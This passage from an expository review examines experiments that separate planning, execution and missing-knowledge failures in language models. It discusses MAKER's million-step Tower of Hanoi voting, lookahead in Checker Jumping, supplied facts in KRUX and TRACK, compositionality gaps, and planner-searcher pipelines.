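MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used no tools and made a separate round of calls for each of the 1,048,575 moves in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the position it led to. An ordinary program passed that position to the next call but didn't work out any moves.

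The strategy matters because it removes the need to plan. Under the standard rule, the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always one peg along in the same direction. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A model call can apply this rule without any information about the rest of the solution.

To catch errors, MAKER samples answers for the same move until one has *k* more votes than any other. It used *k* = 3, so a score of 3–0 or 4–1 settles the move, but 3–1 requires another vote.

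The chance that the right answer wins follows from a simple comparison. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new series ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins:

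chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the per-move accuracy raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows it for 20 disks.

| Errors in a single call | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

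Even if one call in ten were wrong, a lead of eight votes would be enough to solve the puzzle about 98 per cent of the time. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

Voting works best when each call handles a small piece of the puzzle. If one call wrote 1,000 moves with 99 per cent accuracy on each, it would so rarely get them all right that the expected cost per move would be about 23,000 times higher than with one move per call.

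The formula assumes that errors are independent, and MAKER discards suspicious replies to bring its votes closer to independence. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, so the system cut replies off at 750 tokens. It also threw away replies in the wrong format instead of repairing them. Without these rules, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Even with the rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

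The experiment shows that text-only execution of a known strategy can be reliable over a million steps. It also helps explain the collapse at eight disks. When each call made one move, error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Among the proprietary models that the MAKER researchers compared, the lowest error rate per move belonged to o3-mini, which had collapsed in Apple's test. The extra disks therefore probably didn't make its moves less accurate in that test. More likely causes are having to write the whole solution in one answer and having no simple rule for the next move.

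MAKER does not test planning, because the prompt supplied the strategy. The paper describes a preliminary version in which models also propose how to divide a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. With three votes per move, the method also needs more than three million model calls to solve a puzzle that a program of a few lines can solve.

### Moves that fail every time

Voting helps only when a call is right more often than it is wrong. If a call is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers agree, more votes make the result worse. The right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2 per cent of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

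Pushkin and Abbé found moves like this in Checker Jumping. They gave the models a rule that identifies a good move in any position, so the models didn't need to search, and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. In Checker Jumping it was nearly perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 of each colour.

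Most of these mistakes occurred when the models wrote out the new position. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, so its board was one cell short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. Pushkin and Abbé note that transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol, and suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, might help. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so mixing models might keep wrong answers from winning a majority.

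Their own solution, LEAD, makes the model look ahead. At each position, the system first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies match. Otherwise, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the move in question, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

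This works because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50 per cent of the time when it started at that position, 74 per cent when it started one move earlier and 100 per cent when it started two moves earlier. A correct first move also made the later moves in a sequence more accurate, especially for GPT-5.2.

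The table shows the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles each method solved, mostly over 50 runs.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
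| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Success did not fall steadily as the puzzles got longer. GPT-5.2 with voting solved nearly all the puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, because one bad move is enough to ruin every run. At 14, Qwen did best with plain voting, so lookahead is not always better.

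For GPT-5.2 on the 17-checker puzzle and Qwen on the 16-checker puzzle, the quick check often accepted a wrong answer because all the replies agreed on it. Pushkin and Abbé increased the check to 70 replies in these two cases after seeing that the normal setting would give almost no successes. The 17-checker solutions used about 43.5 million tokens each, or about 135,000 per move.

Lookahead in effect restores some of the context that MAKER removes. A model given only one position per call makes fewer errors on average than it does in one long answer, but it can't use the surrounding moves to correct a mistake on a difficult one. The failures at this stage are simple execution errors, since the models had the right rule but miscounted identical letters.

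### A limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo and colleagues draw the opposite lesson in *The Deterministic Horizon*, which also proposed the rise in error rate with length discussed earlier. They report that models lose track of exact states after about 19 to 31 steps, and they argue that models should hand such work to a tool. In their main task, the model starts with a row of numbers in order and must find a sequence of swaps between neighbours that produces a given arrangement. The difficulty is the smallest number of swaps needed. The tool is a search program that takes the starting and target arrangements and returns the complete list of swaps.

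The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o in per cent.

| Swaps needed | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5 | 94.2 |
| 11–20 | 64.5 | 93.8 |
| 21–30 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8 | 89.4 |
| 41–50 | 13.9 | 86.7 |
| More than 50 | 6.6 | 82.3 |

Across 12 models, accuracy on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps was 17 to 42 per cent without the solver and 76 to 94 per cent with it.

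The threshold is the number of swaps at which a model's accuracy without the tool falls below 50 per cent, and it ranges from 19 for Qwen2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini. It does not mark where the tool starts to do better than the model, because the solver did better at every difficulty, including the easiest. The 50 per cent cutoff is arbitrary. By the same fitted formula, a user who needed GPT-4o to be right 95 per cent of the time should call the tool after two or three swaps.

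The solver both plans and executes, so the gap between the two columns doesn't separate planning failures from execution failures. The errors that remain with the solver come from how the model uses it, such as copying the puzzle incorrectly. Labelled traces suggest that the failures without the solver were mostly in execution. In 2,847 failed traces from all eight task families, 35 per cent put an element in the wrong place when updating the state and 27 per cent applied the right operation incorrectly. Another 21 per cent stopped before reaching the target, 11 per cent went in circles and 6 per cent contained impossible states. This fits the main puzzle, where planning is simple because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the row one step closer.

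Guo and colleagues' data don't establish the claim in their conference slides that long reasoning causes the failures. Accuracy fell as the puzzles needed more swaps, but puzzles with more swaps also need longer reasoning, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. When they changed only the prompt, to encourage longer reasoning on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by about one point.

There is better evidence that the limit is hard to raise within a single answer. Telling the model how many swaps it needed added only 4 to 7 points. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points on the puzzles with more than 20 swaps, although this result comes from only one small model.

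Without a tool, MAKER completed more than 30,000 times as many steps as the highest of these thresholds. The results are compatible because Guo and colleagues asked for the whole solution in one answer and supplied no strategy, while MAKER supplied a strategy and started afresh at every move. Starting afresh kept MAKER's error rate low, as Guo and colleagues' explanation of the errors would predict. Their threshold therefore applies to a single long answer and is a poor guide to what a text-only pipeline can do. In their plain-language summary, Guo and colleagues go too far when they advise that a model should stop reasoning and use an outside tool beyond the threshold.

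According to the slides, their conclusion would change if reasoning without tools matched 76 to 94 per cent accuracy beyond the threshold. MAKER's complete solution and GPT-5.2's 80 per cent on 323-move Checker Jumping both reach that level, though on different puzzles and with the strategy supplied.

Guo and colleagues did not test splitting the work between calls, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The error rate just after a correct step was 3.1 per cent. If separate calls made each swap with that error rate, they would complete 60 swaps about 15 per cent of the time without voting, and 99.8 per cent of the time if calls voted on each swap until one answer led by three. This estimate assumes independent errors, and a few moves of the kind found in Checker Jumping would be enough to invalidate it. Voting would also take about 190 calls, whereas the solver needs one.

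## Experiments that supply missing facts

In the puzzles, the prompt contained every fact the model needed. Questions about science, medicine or current events can also require facts that the model lacks or fails to recall. Putting the facts in the prompt has removed almost nine in ten of the failures on questions about recent changes in the world, about a fifth of those on graduate-level science questions and almost none of those on programming problems.

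### A strong model's facts in a weak model's prompt

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces KRUX, a method that gives one model facts taken from another model's reasoning. A source model answers a question with a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 then lists each fact, definition or mechanism in that chain of thought as a general statement, leaving out anything specific to the question. The researchers give the model under test this list followed by the question, and average the results over five random orders of the list.

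One of their main tests was GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level, four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of both that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on R1's worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on GPQA in per cent.

| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 47.2 |
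| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on mathematics | 36.2 | 53.8 |

Giving Qwen2.5 7B facts from R1 raised its score by 12 points. A list of facts extracted from Qwen's own trace left the score unchanged at 34.2 per cent, and fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning raised it by only four points. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck in scientific problem solving.

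Most of the failures remained even with the facts supplied. Qwen2.5 7B got 65 per cent of the questions wrong alone and 53 per cent wrong with R1's facts, which is about 18 per cent fewer failures. Lucky guesses hide part of the gain. If the model picks an option at random whenever it can't solve a question, it solved about 14 per cent of the questions alone and 30 per cent with the facts. On that estimate, the facts roughly doubled the share of questions it could solve, but it still couldn't solve 70 per cent of them.

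R1's facts helped about as much before the fine-tuning as after it. They raised Qwen's score by 12 points before and 14 after, and Llama's by 15 before and 18 after. Few questions therefore seem to have needed both kinds of help.

The 39.5 per cent for the tuned Qwen model is slightly uncertain, because the paper also lists it as that model's score with its own facts in the prompt. This probably matters little, because the paper's two scores for a version tuned on both mathematics and science are close: 40.6 per cent in one place and 40.8 in the column with the ambiguous figure.

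The choice of extractor raises a more important doubt. When Li, Liu and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3 30B, extract the facts from R1's traces, Qwen2.5 7B's gain over its own facts fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the gain fell from 9.8 to 4.6 points. The traces came from the same source, so a good part of the gain depended on which statements the extractor wrote down and how it phrased them.

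### Did the model lack the facts or fail to recall them?

Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from R1's facts could reflect either knowledge a model lacked or knowledge it had but did not recall. They did use a recall test to try to separate these two explanations for the gain from fine-tuning.

For the test, a language model turned facts from the maths-tuned models' traces into multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and four to six wrong ones. One question was what causes hyperfine structure in a certain kind of spectroscopy. On the facts from GPQA, the original Qwen model scored 72.3 per cent and the tuned one 73.0. The two Llama models scored 70.9 and 68.9. Training on mathematics added no science knowledge that the test could detect.

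The original models then received the tuned models' facts. Qwen scored 36.9 per cent on GPQA with these facts, up from 34.2 with its own, and 63.7 on MMLU-Pro, up from 59.0. Llama rose from 47.7 to 53.9 on MMLU-Pro. If both versions store the same facts, these gains mean that the tuned version is better at recalling the useful ones, and that the original model's problem is failing to recall what it knows.

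This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thinner than the matching scores suggest. The gain on GPQA was about 12 questions, and reordering the facts alone moved the scores by one or two points. The MMLU-Pro gains are more convincing. Another weakness is that the recall test measures recognition, which is easier than recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise answers in multiple-choice questions that they could not produce unprompted. The tuned Qwen model scored only 73 per cent on questions about statements from its own traces, so either the test misses some knowledge or the model writes statements that its stored knowledge doesn't reliably support.

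Most importantly, the recall test did not include R1's facts, which produced the 12-point gain. A model with 7 billion parameters may lack many of them. Calderon and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models on Wikipedia facts and found that the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for the largest, with 27 billion. This fits the bound on how many facts a given number of parameters can hold. As the models grew, more of their errors came from recall, which failed for up to 33 per cent of all the facts even when the models could think first.

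The largest models' factual errors are mostly failures to recall facts they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. Without thinking, however, it could recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, against 85 per cent of the popular ones. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they had not stored. Even after thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts.

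A text-only pipeline can recover some facts that the model has stored but failed to recall, either with a longer chain of thought or perhaps with a separate call that asks for the fact directly. These methods cannot supply facts the model has not stored.

### Facts that carry part of the plan

Giving a weaker model a list of facts from a strong model's solution also gives it part of the plan, because the list shows which facts it needs. In the question about the northernmost founding capital, a prompt that gave only the latitudes of Berlin and Amsterdam would also remove the need to identify the six founders.

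One example question in the KRUX paper describes a therapy in which a molecule makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures plays no part in it. The options are a lariat, antisense, R-loops and a polyA tail, and the intended answer is R-loops. The list extracted from R1's trace includes a general statement that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of gene processing. It also includes statements that the polyA tail has nothing to do with skipping sections, that lariats form during normal processing and that the therapeutic molecules are antisense. The list therefore covers all four options and narrows the choice to R-loops and the polyA tail.

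Li, Liu and colleagues checked for leaked answers in two ways. They read the facts from 100 traces and found none that exposed the final answer. The R-loops list passes this check even though it gives the model a lot of help. They also gave each model the facts from its own trace, reasoning that a change in score would indicate leaked answers or steps. This check detects an extractor that adds its own knowledge, but it cannot detect one that passes on the trace's conclusion, because a model given its own conclusion will usually give the same answer and get the same score.

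They concede in the limitations section that supplied facts narrow the search for a solution, so they treat the gains as an upper bound on the benefit of recall. A cleaner control would mix R1's facts with true statements on the same topic that the solution doesn't use. If the gains remained, they would be more likely to come from the facts themselves than from a narrower search.

### Questions selected because more thinking solved them

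Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this. Li, Liu and colleagues built SciReas-Pro, a set of 1,260 difficult science questions, and attributed 90 per cent of the 80 failures they examined to insufficient reasoning. GPT-4.1, which also judged the questions, attributed 91 per cent to it.

The selection method largely explains this. The researchers ran o3-mini and o4-mini on 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, with both a low and a high limit on thinking. They kept the questions that at least one of the models got wrong with little thinking and right with more. A model that solves a question after thinking longer, with no outside help, must already have known the facts it needed, unless it guessed. The method therefore removes almost every question that the models fail for lack of knowledge before anyone assigns causes to the errors.

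Thinking helps models recall stored facts as well as work out conclusions, so some failures that the reviewers attributed to weak reasoning may have been failures to recall. The reviewers saw one wrong answer and one right answer. If a fact appeared only in the right one, the model could have failed either to recall it or to work it out.

The selection method will also have included some questions by chance, because it doesn't control for lucky second attempts. On SciEval, one of the ten benchmarks, o3-mini scored 83.8 per cent with little thinking and 83.4 per cent with more, so the extra thinking lost it more correct answers than it gained.

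The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and questions. A small model often benefits from being given facts on ordinary GPQA questions, while a larger reasoning model mostly needs more thinking on questions it can solve that way. Neither the 18 per cent nor the 90 per cent figure applies to scientific questions in general.

### Knowing every part and missing the whole

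A model can also know each fact and fail to combine them. For example, it sometimes knows when the telephone was invented and when the first powered flight took place but can't say which came first. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every part correctly.

One possible explanation is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. To answer a two-step question immediately, a model has to find the intermediate fact in its earlier layers and use it in the later ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work showing that later layers often fail to use the intermediate fact even after the model has found it. If the model writes the intermediate fact down, it can use all its layers for the second step.

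Measurements broadly support this account, because the gap shrinks when models reason in writing. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) compared models on four tasks with 100 examples each:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

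The gap shrank as Llama models grew to 70 billion parameters, but not beyond that size. Other estimates vary widely. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18 per cent of two-step questions after getting both parts right. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models for facts such as the birthday of a person's friend. For a held-out group of people, models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday but almost always failed the combined question.

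A model can answer one part correctly without knowing the fact reliably, so the gap can include failures of recall. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude these failures in *Composition Collapse*. They wrote 390 questions about the dates of historical events and counted a question only if the model gave consistent, correct answers to every fact under several phrasings and also answered each part separately. They tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

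Three models that knew the facts about equally well differed sharply on questions about two events. Qwen3 8B got none wrong, Qwen2.5 7B got 12 per cent wrong, and DeepHermes 3, which was trained to imitate reasoning traces, got 47 per cent wrong. Each percentage comes from only 17 to 25 questions. Longer questions were much harder. Qwen2.5 7B got 70 per cent of those with about four events wrong, and 81 per cent of those with about eight.

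Part of the difficulty comes from the instructions, which limited the models to between one and four short sentences of reasoning. That leaves little room to recall eight dates and sort them. Qwen3 8B had failed 32 questions with four or more events that still qualified, and it solved 23 of them when it could use its full thinking mode. Its failure rate in that mode stayed between 19 and 29 per cent regardless of the number of events. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 failures and found that in 28 per cent of them the reasoning was largely right and the error was in the format or the scoring.

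Yu and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, usually failed to combine facts even when the prompt supplied them all. They gave it 165 questions about invented families, places and quantities, and it answered all the parts correctly for only 36 of them. They report that it got the full question wrong in 89 per cent of those 36 cases, although their figures for the separate question types add up to 28 of 36, or 78 per cent.

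These failures fit the definition of an execution error better than that of a planning error. The plan for ranking events by date is to find the dates and sort them, and the question practically states it. Training results also support this reading. After reinforcement learning on questions with two and four events, Qwen2.5 7B's failure rate on four-event questions fell from 70 to 25 per cent, while its knowledge of the facts barely changed. On eight-event questions, which it had not trained on, the rate fell only from 81 to 74 per cent. The model had learned to handle a familiar number of events much better than to apply the method to any number.

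DepthQA, a dataset that Miyoung Ko and colleagues published in 2024, extends the idea to questions that need more than a chain of facts. It breaks a complex question into simpler ones at three levels: recalling a concept, applying a procedure and analysing a problem strategically. Ko and colleagues measured how often models answered the simpler questions but failed the complex one, and how often they did the reverse. Smaller models were more inconsistent in both directions. The reverse cases are a reason for caution about the whole approach, because a model can fail a component question and still be able to solve the larger problem. Leading models through the simpler questions first improved their answers to the complex ones.

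### Supplying only the facts a model lacks

KRUX supplies every fact in a strong model's trace, including those the weaker model already knows. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, supply only the facts the tested model lacks. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. They divide each question into the facts it requires and ask the model about each fact ten times. If the model's most common answer is wrong, they count the fact as unknown and put it in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

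| Model | Wikipedia, alone | With missing facts | Programming, alone | With missing facts | Mathematics, alone | With missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 90.9 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8 | 91.6 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | 93.7 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |

Feng, Chen and colleagues emphasise that supplying the facts helped little in most settings and sometimes made the results worse. But on the Wikipedia questions, it removed almost nine in ten of the failures of the Qwen3 models and GPT-4.1 mini. Those questions ask, for example, where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, as of September 2025. The models' training data ended before some of the relevant changes, so the models lacked much of this knowledge and could not have recovered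 it by planning better.

The Llama models gained almost nothing, even though Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points from supplied facts in KRUX. The cause may be how this experiment presented the facts to these models.

In programming, the facts were the correct ways to call functions in software libraries. The models already knew more of these, so there was less to supply. Even with the missing facts in its prompt, o4-mini respected all the required facts in 77 per cent of its solutions, but only 41 per cent respected them and worked. The failures in the other 36 per cent must have come from planning or execution.

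In the mathematics questions, "fact" is a loose term. For example, one fact is the length of the missing side of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and another side of 3. This is a solved subgoal, like the steps revealed in *STaD*, so supplying it gives the model part of the plan and part of the execution. The strongest models already solved most of these problems, so they had little room to improve.

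TRACK also includes a partial test of whether supplying only the relevant facts gives away the plan. Feng, Chen and colleagues pooled the missing facts from up to 500 questions and gave the model the whole pool, so it had to find the relevant ones. On the Wikipedia questions, they counted an answer as a success only if it was right and its reasoning agreed with every required fact. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time both with its own question's facts and with the facts pooled from 500 questions. Qwen3 8B fell from 77.7 to 51.5 per cent, and Qwen3 1.7B from 83.6 to 22.2 per cent.

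Selecting the facts for GPT-4.1 mini therefore barely helped it on these questions. Selection could still have helped models in KRUX, however. A question about the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse names each link in the chain, so a model can tell which fact to look for next. GPQA questions rarely do this, and selecting the relevant concepts may be the hard part.

### Lemmas for research-level proofs

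In mathematics, facts and plans are hard to separate. Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, gave models 34 proof tasks from 11 robotics papers. Finding the best route for a robot is often too slow, so engineers use faster algorithms with a guarantee, such as that the route will be at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. The 1.5 in this example is the approximation ratio. The models had to prove each algorithm's guarantee and, in some settings, also work out the ratio.

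In some settings, the prompt included the lemmas (intermediate results) that the published proof relies on, the correct ratio, or both. The table shows how many of the 34 proofs succeeded.

| Prompt includes | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and algorithm only | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lemmas | 11 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Correct ratio | 11 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Lemmas and ratio | 17 | 13 | 14 | 11 |

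Supplying lemmas more than doubled the total number of successes, from 21 to 48. A general prompt template for step-by-step reasoning had no comparable effect. The average reasoning score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 3.7 with neither lemmas nor the template, 3.6 with only the template, and 4.9 with only lemmas. Yang, Tazwar and colleagues conclude that relevant domain knowledge matters far more than prompting strategy.

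The result is sound as a comparison of prompts, but "domain knowledge" understates what the lemmas contain. The paper's own example is a classic algorithm for finding a short round trip through a set of points. It joins the points into a tree, adds links between certain pairs and turns the result into a tour. One lemma bounds the tree's length by that of the shortest tour, and another bounds the total length of the added links by half of that. Together they show that the algorithm's tour is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one. These lemmas are the subgoals of the proof, so a model that receives them has most of its plan. The models still had to apply the lemmas, and they often did so without checking that the conditions held.

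Yang, Tazwar and colleagues removed the names of all algorithms and problems from the tasks, because a well-known name could prompt a model to produce a fluent proof that it had probably memorised. If so, the model had stored some of the knowledge that seemed missing and only needed a cue to recall it. The lemmas may also have worked partly as cues.

The numbers are small. Qwen3.5 solved 15 proofs with the lemmas but 11 when it also had the ratio, even though the second task was easier, so a difference of four proofs could be chance. The two settings that supply the ratio also look slightly better than they should, because a proof can succeed there without the model finding the ratio itself. GPT-5.2 graded the proofs and was also one of the models tested, although four researchers checked a share of its judgements.

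### Knowledge and reasoning scores in medicine

Some researchers sort questions by the ability they mainly test and compare the scores, without supplying any facts. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate medical questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that need mainly a remembered fact. It placed only 32.8 per cent of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks in the reasoning group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, answered 56.9 per cent of the knowledge questions and 44.8 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, and the other models also did worse on the reasoning questions.

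Although HuatuoGPT-o1 scores lower on the reasoning group, more than 60 per cent of its errors would fall on questions that call mainly for a fact if it met the two kinds in the same proportions as the benchmarks contain them. In every 100 questions, it would get 29 knowledge questions and 18 reasoning questions wrong. These figures count where the errors fall, not what causes them, since a model can fail a reasoning question because it lacks one of the facts involved.

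Another approach is to ask each model the same questions twice, first for an immediate answer and then with a chain of thought. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the change after thinking as a measure of reasoning. Across 15 models on MMLU, thinking raised scores by an average of 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 3 in political science. They argue that scores fell because reasoning cannot fill a gap in knowledge and introduces new mistakes.

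That explanation fits models that think only when prompted to, especially small ones. After thinking, Qwen2.5 1.5B changed 33 per cent of its correct immediate answers to wrong ones, whereas the 32B version changed 7 per cent. But QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, improved in 12 of the 13 subject areas, including by 10.5 points in law. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this is because thinking can help a model recall a stored fact. The difference between the scores with and without thinking therefore combines better recall with better reasoning and doesn't measure either one alone.

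Other methods score the trace itself, by checking whether each statement in it is true or whether the trace agrees with the facts the question requires. They can catch right answers that rest on wrong facts. On the Wikipedia questions in TRACK, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34 per cent correctly with the missing facts in its prompt, but its reasoning agreed with all the required facts on only 13 per cent of the questions. Some answers were right by coincidence, as when an outdated officeholder's spouse was born in the same place as the current one's. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that such scoring is limited because a statement can be true and still contribute nothing to the solution.

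## Experiments that give the model search

Search can supply facts a model lacks, but the model still has to plan what to look up, whereas researchers who put facts in a prompt have already chosen which ones matter. Most of the experiments below use a retriever, a program that returns the passages that best match a query. Many of the questions link several facts from Wikipedia, as in HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

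### A large planner with a small searcher

In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) divided the work among three models. A splitter breaks the question into sub-questions and decides when it has enough evidence. A searcher receives one sub-question at a time, without the original question, and returns a short answer with supporting evidence. An answerer, always Qwen3 32B, writes the final answer from the question, the sub-questions and the searcher's reports. The test set had 3,869 questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

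With Qwen3 1.7B as the searcher, replacing Qwen3 1.7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the splitter raised accuracy by 11.3 points, from 27.9 to 39.2 per cent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the splitter, making the same replacement in the searcher added only 2.6 points. Cai, Zhao and Li conclude that the quality of the split sets the limit on accuracy.

The table combines two of their experiments. Each column shows the effect of a larger splitter, and each row shows what changes when the searcher is as large as the splitter.

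| Splitter | Accuracy with a 1.7B searcher (%) | Accuracy with the same model as searcher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 |

The two roles differ less in the middle of the table. Enlarging the splitter from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters added 4.4 points, and then enlarging the searcher by the same amount added another 4.3.

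Nearly half of the 11-point gain comes from the last step, from Qwen3 32B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which changed more than planning ability. Without search, DeepSeek answered 36.7 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen3 32B answered 18.6 per cent. Cai, Zhao and Li ran this check when choosing the answerer. They rejected DeepSeek for that role because it seemed to have many of the answers stored already, but still used it as the largest splitter. A splitter that has the chain of facts stored can write sub-questions that target exactly the right ones, and the answerer reads those sub-questions. The prompt told the splitter not to include guesses, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out. The 11 points therefore reflect stored knowledge as well as planning.

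One example, a question about the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, shows a pure planning failure. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the splitter, the first query was for Hugh's father. The searcher found Alexander Montgomerie, the next query was for Alexander's mother, and the system correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie. With Qwen3 1.7B as the splitter, the first query was for Hugh's mother instead. The searcher correctly returned Anne Livingstone, the next query was for Anne's parents, and the system answered Helenor Hay, Hugh's maternal grandmother.

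Every search result in the failed attempt was correct, so a better search engine would not have helped. The answerer was a much larger model than the splitter and could see the original question, but it had no information about Hugh's father and no way to request it.

Some of the searcher's weakness was also in planning. The 1.7B model ran a second search for only 11 of 6,348 sub-questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, did so for about 40 per cent. Cai, Zhao and Li trained the small model on 2,168 selected examples, some of which needed a second search. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the splitter, accuracy then rose from 39.2 to 41.8 per cent, the same as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the searching. Much of the small model's weakness probably came from not checking whether its first result was enough.

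### Keeping track of what to look up

If planning is the weak point, training a model to plan should help on questions that need several searches and make little difference on questions that need one. Qian, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Plan Before Search* (2026) on 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to write an ordered list of sub-questions before the first search, and compared them with models trained with AutoRefine, an earlier method that teaches models to search and summarise but not to plan in advance.

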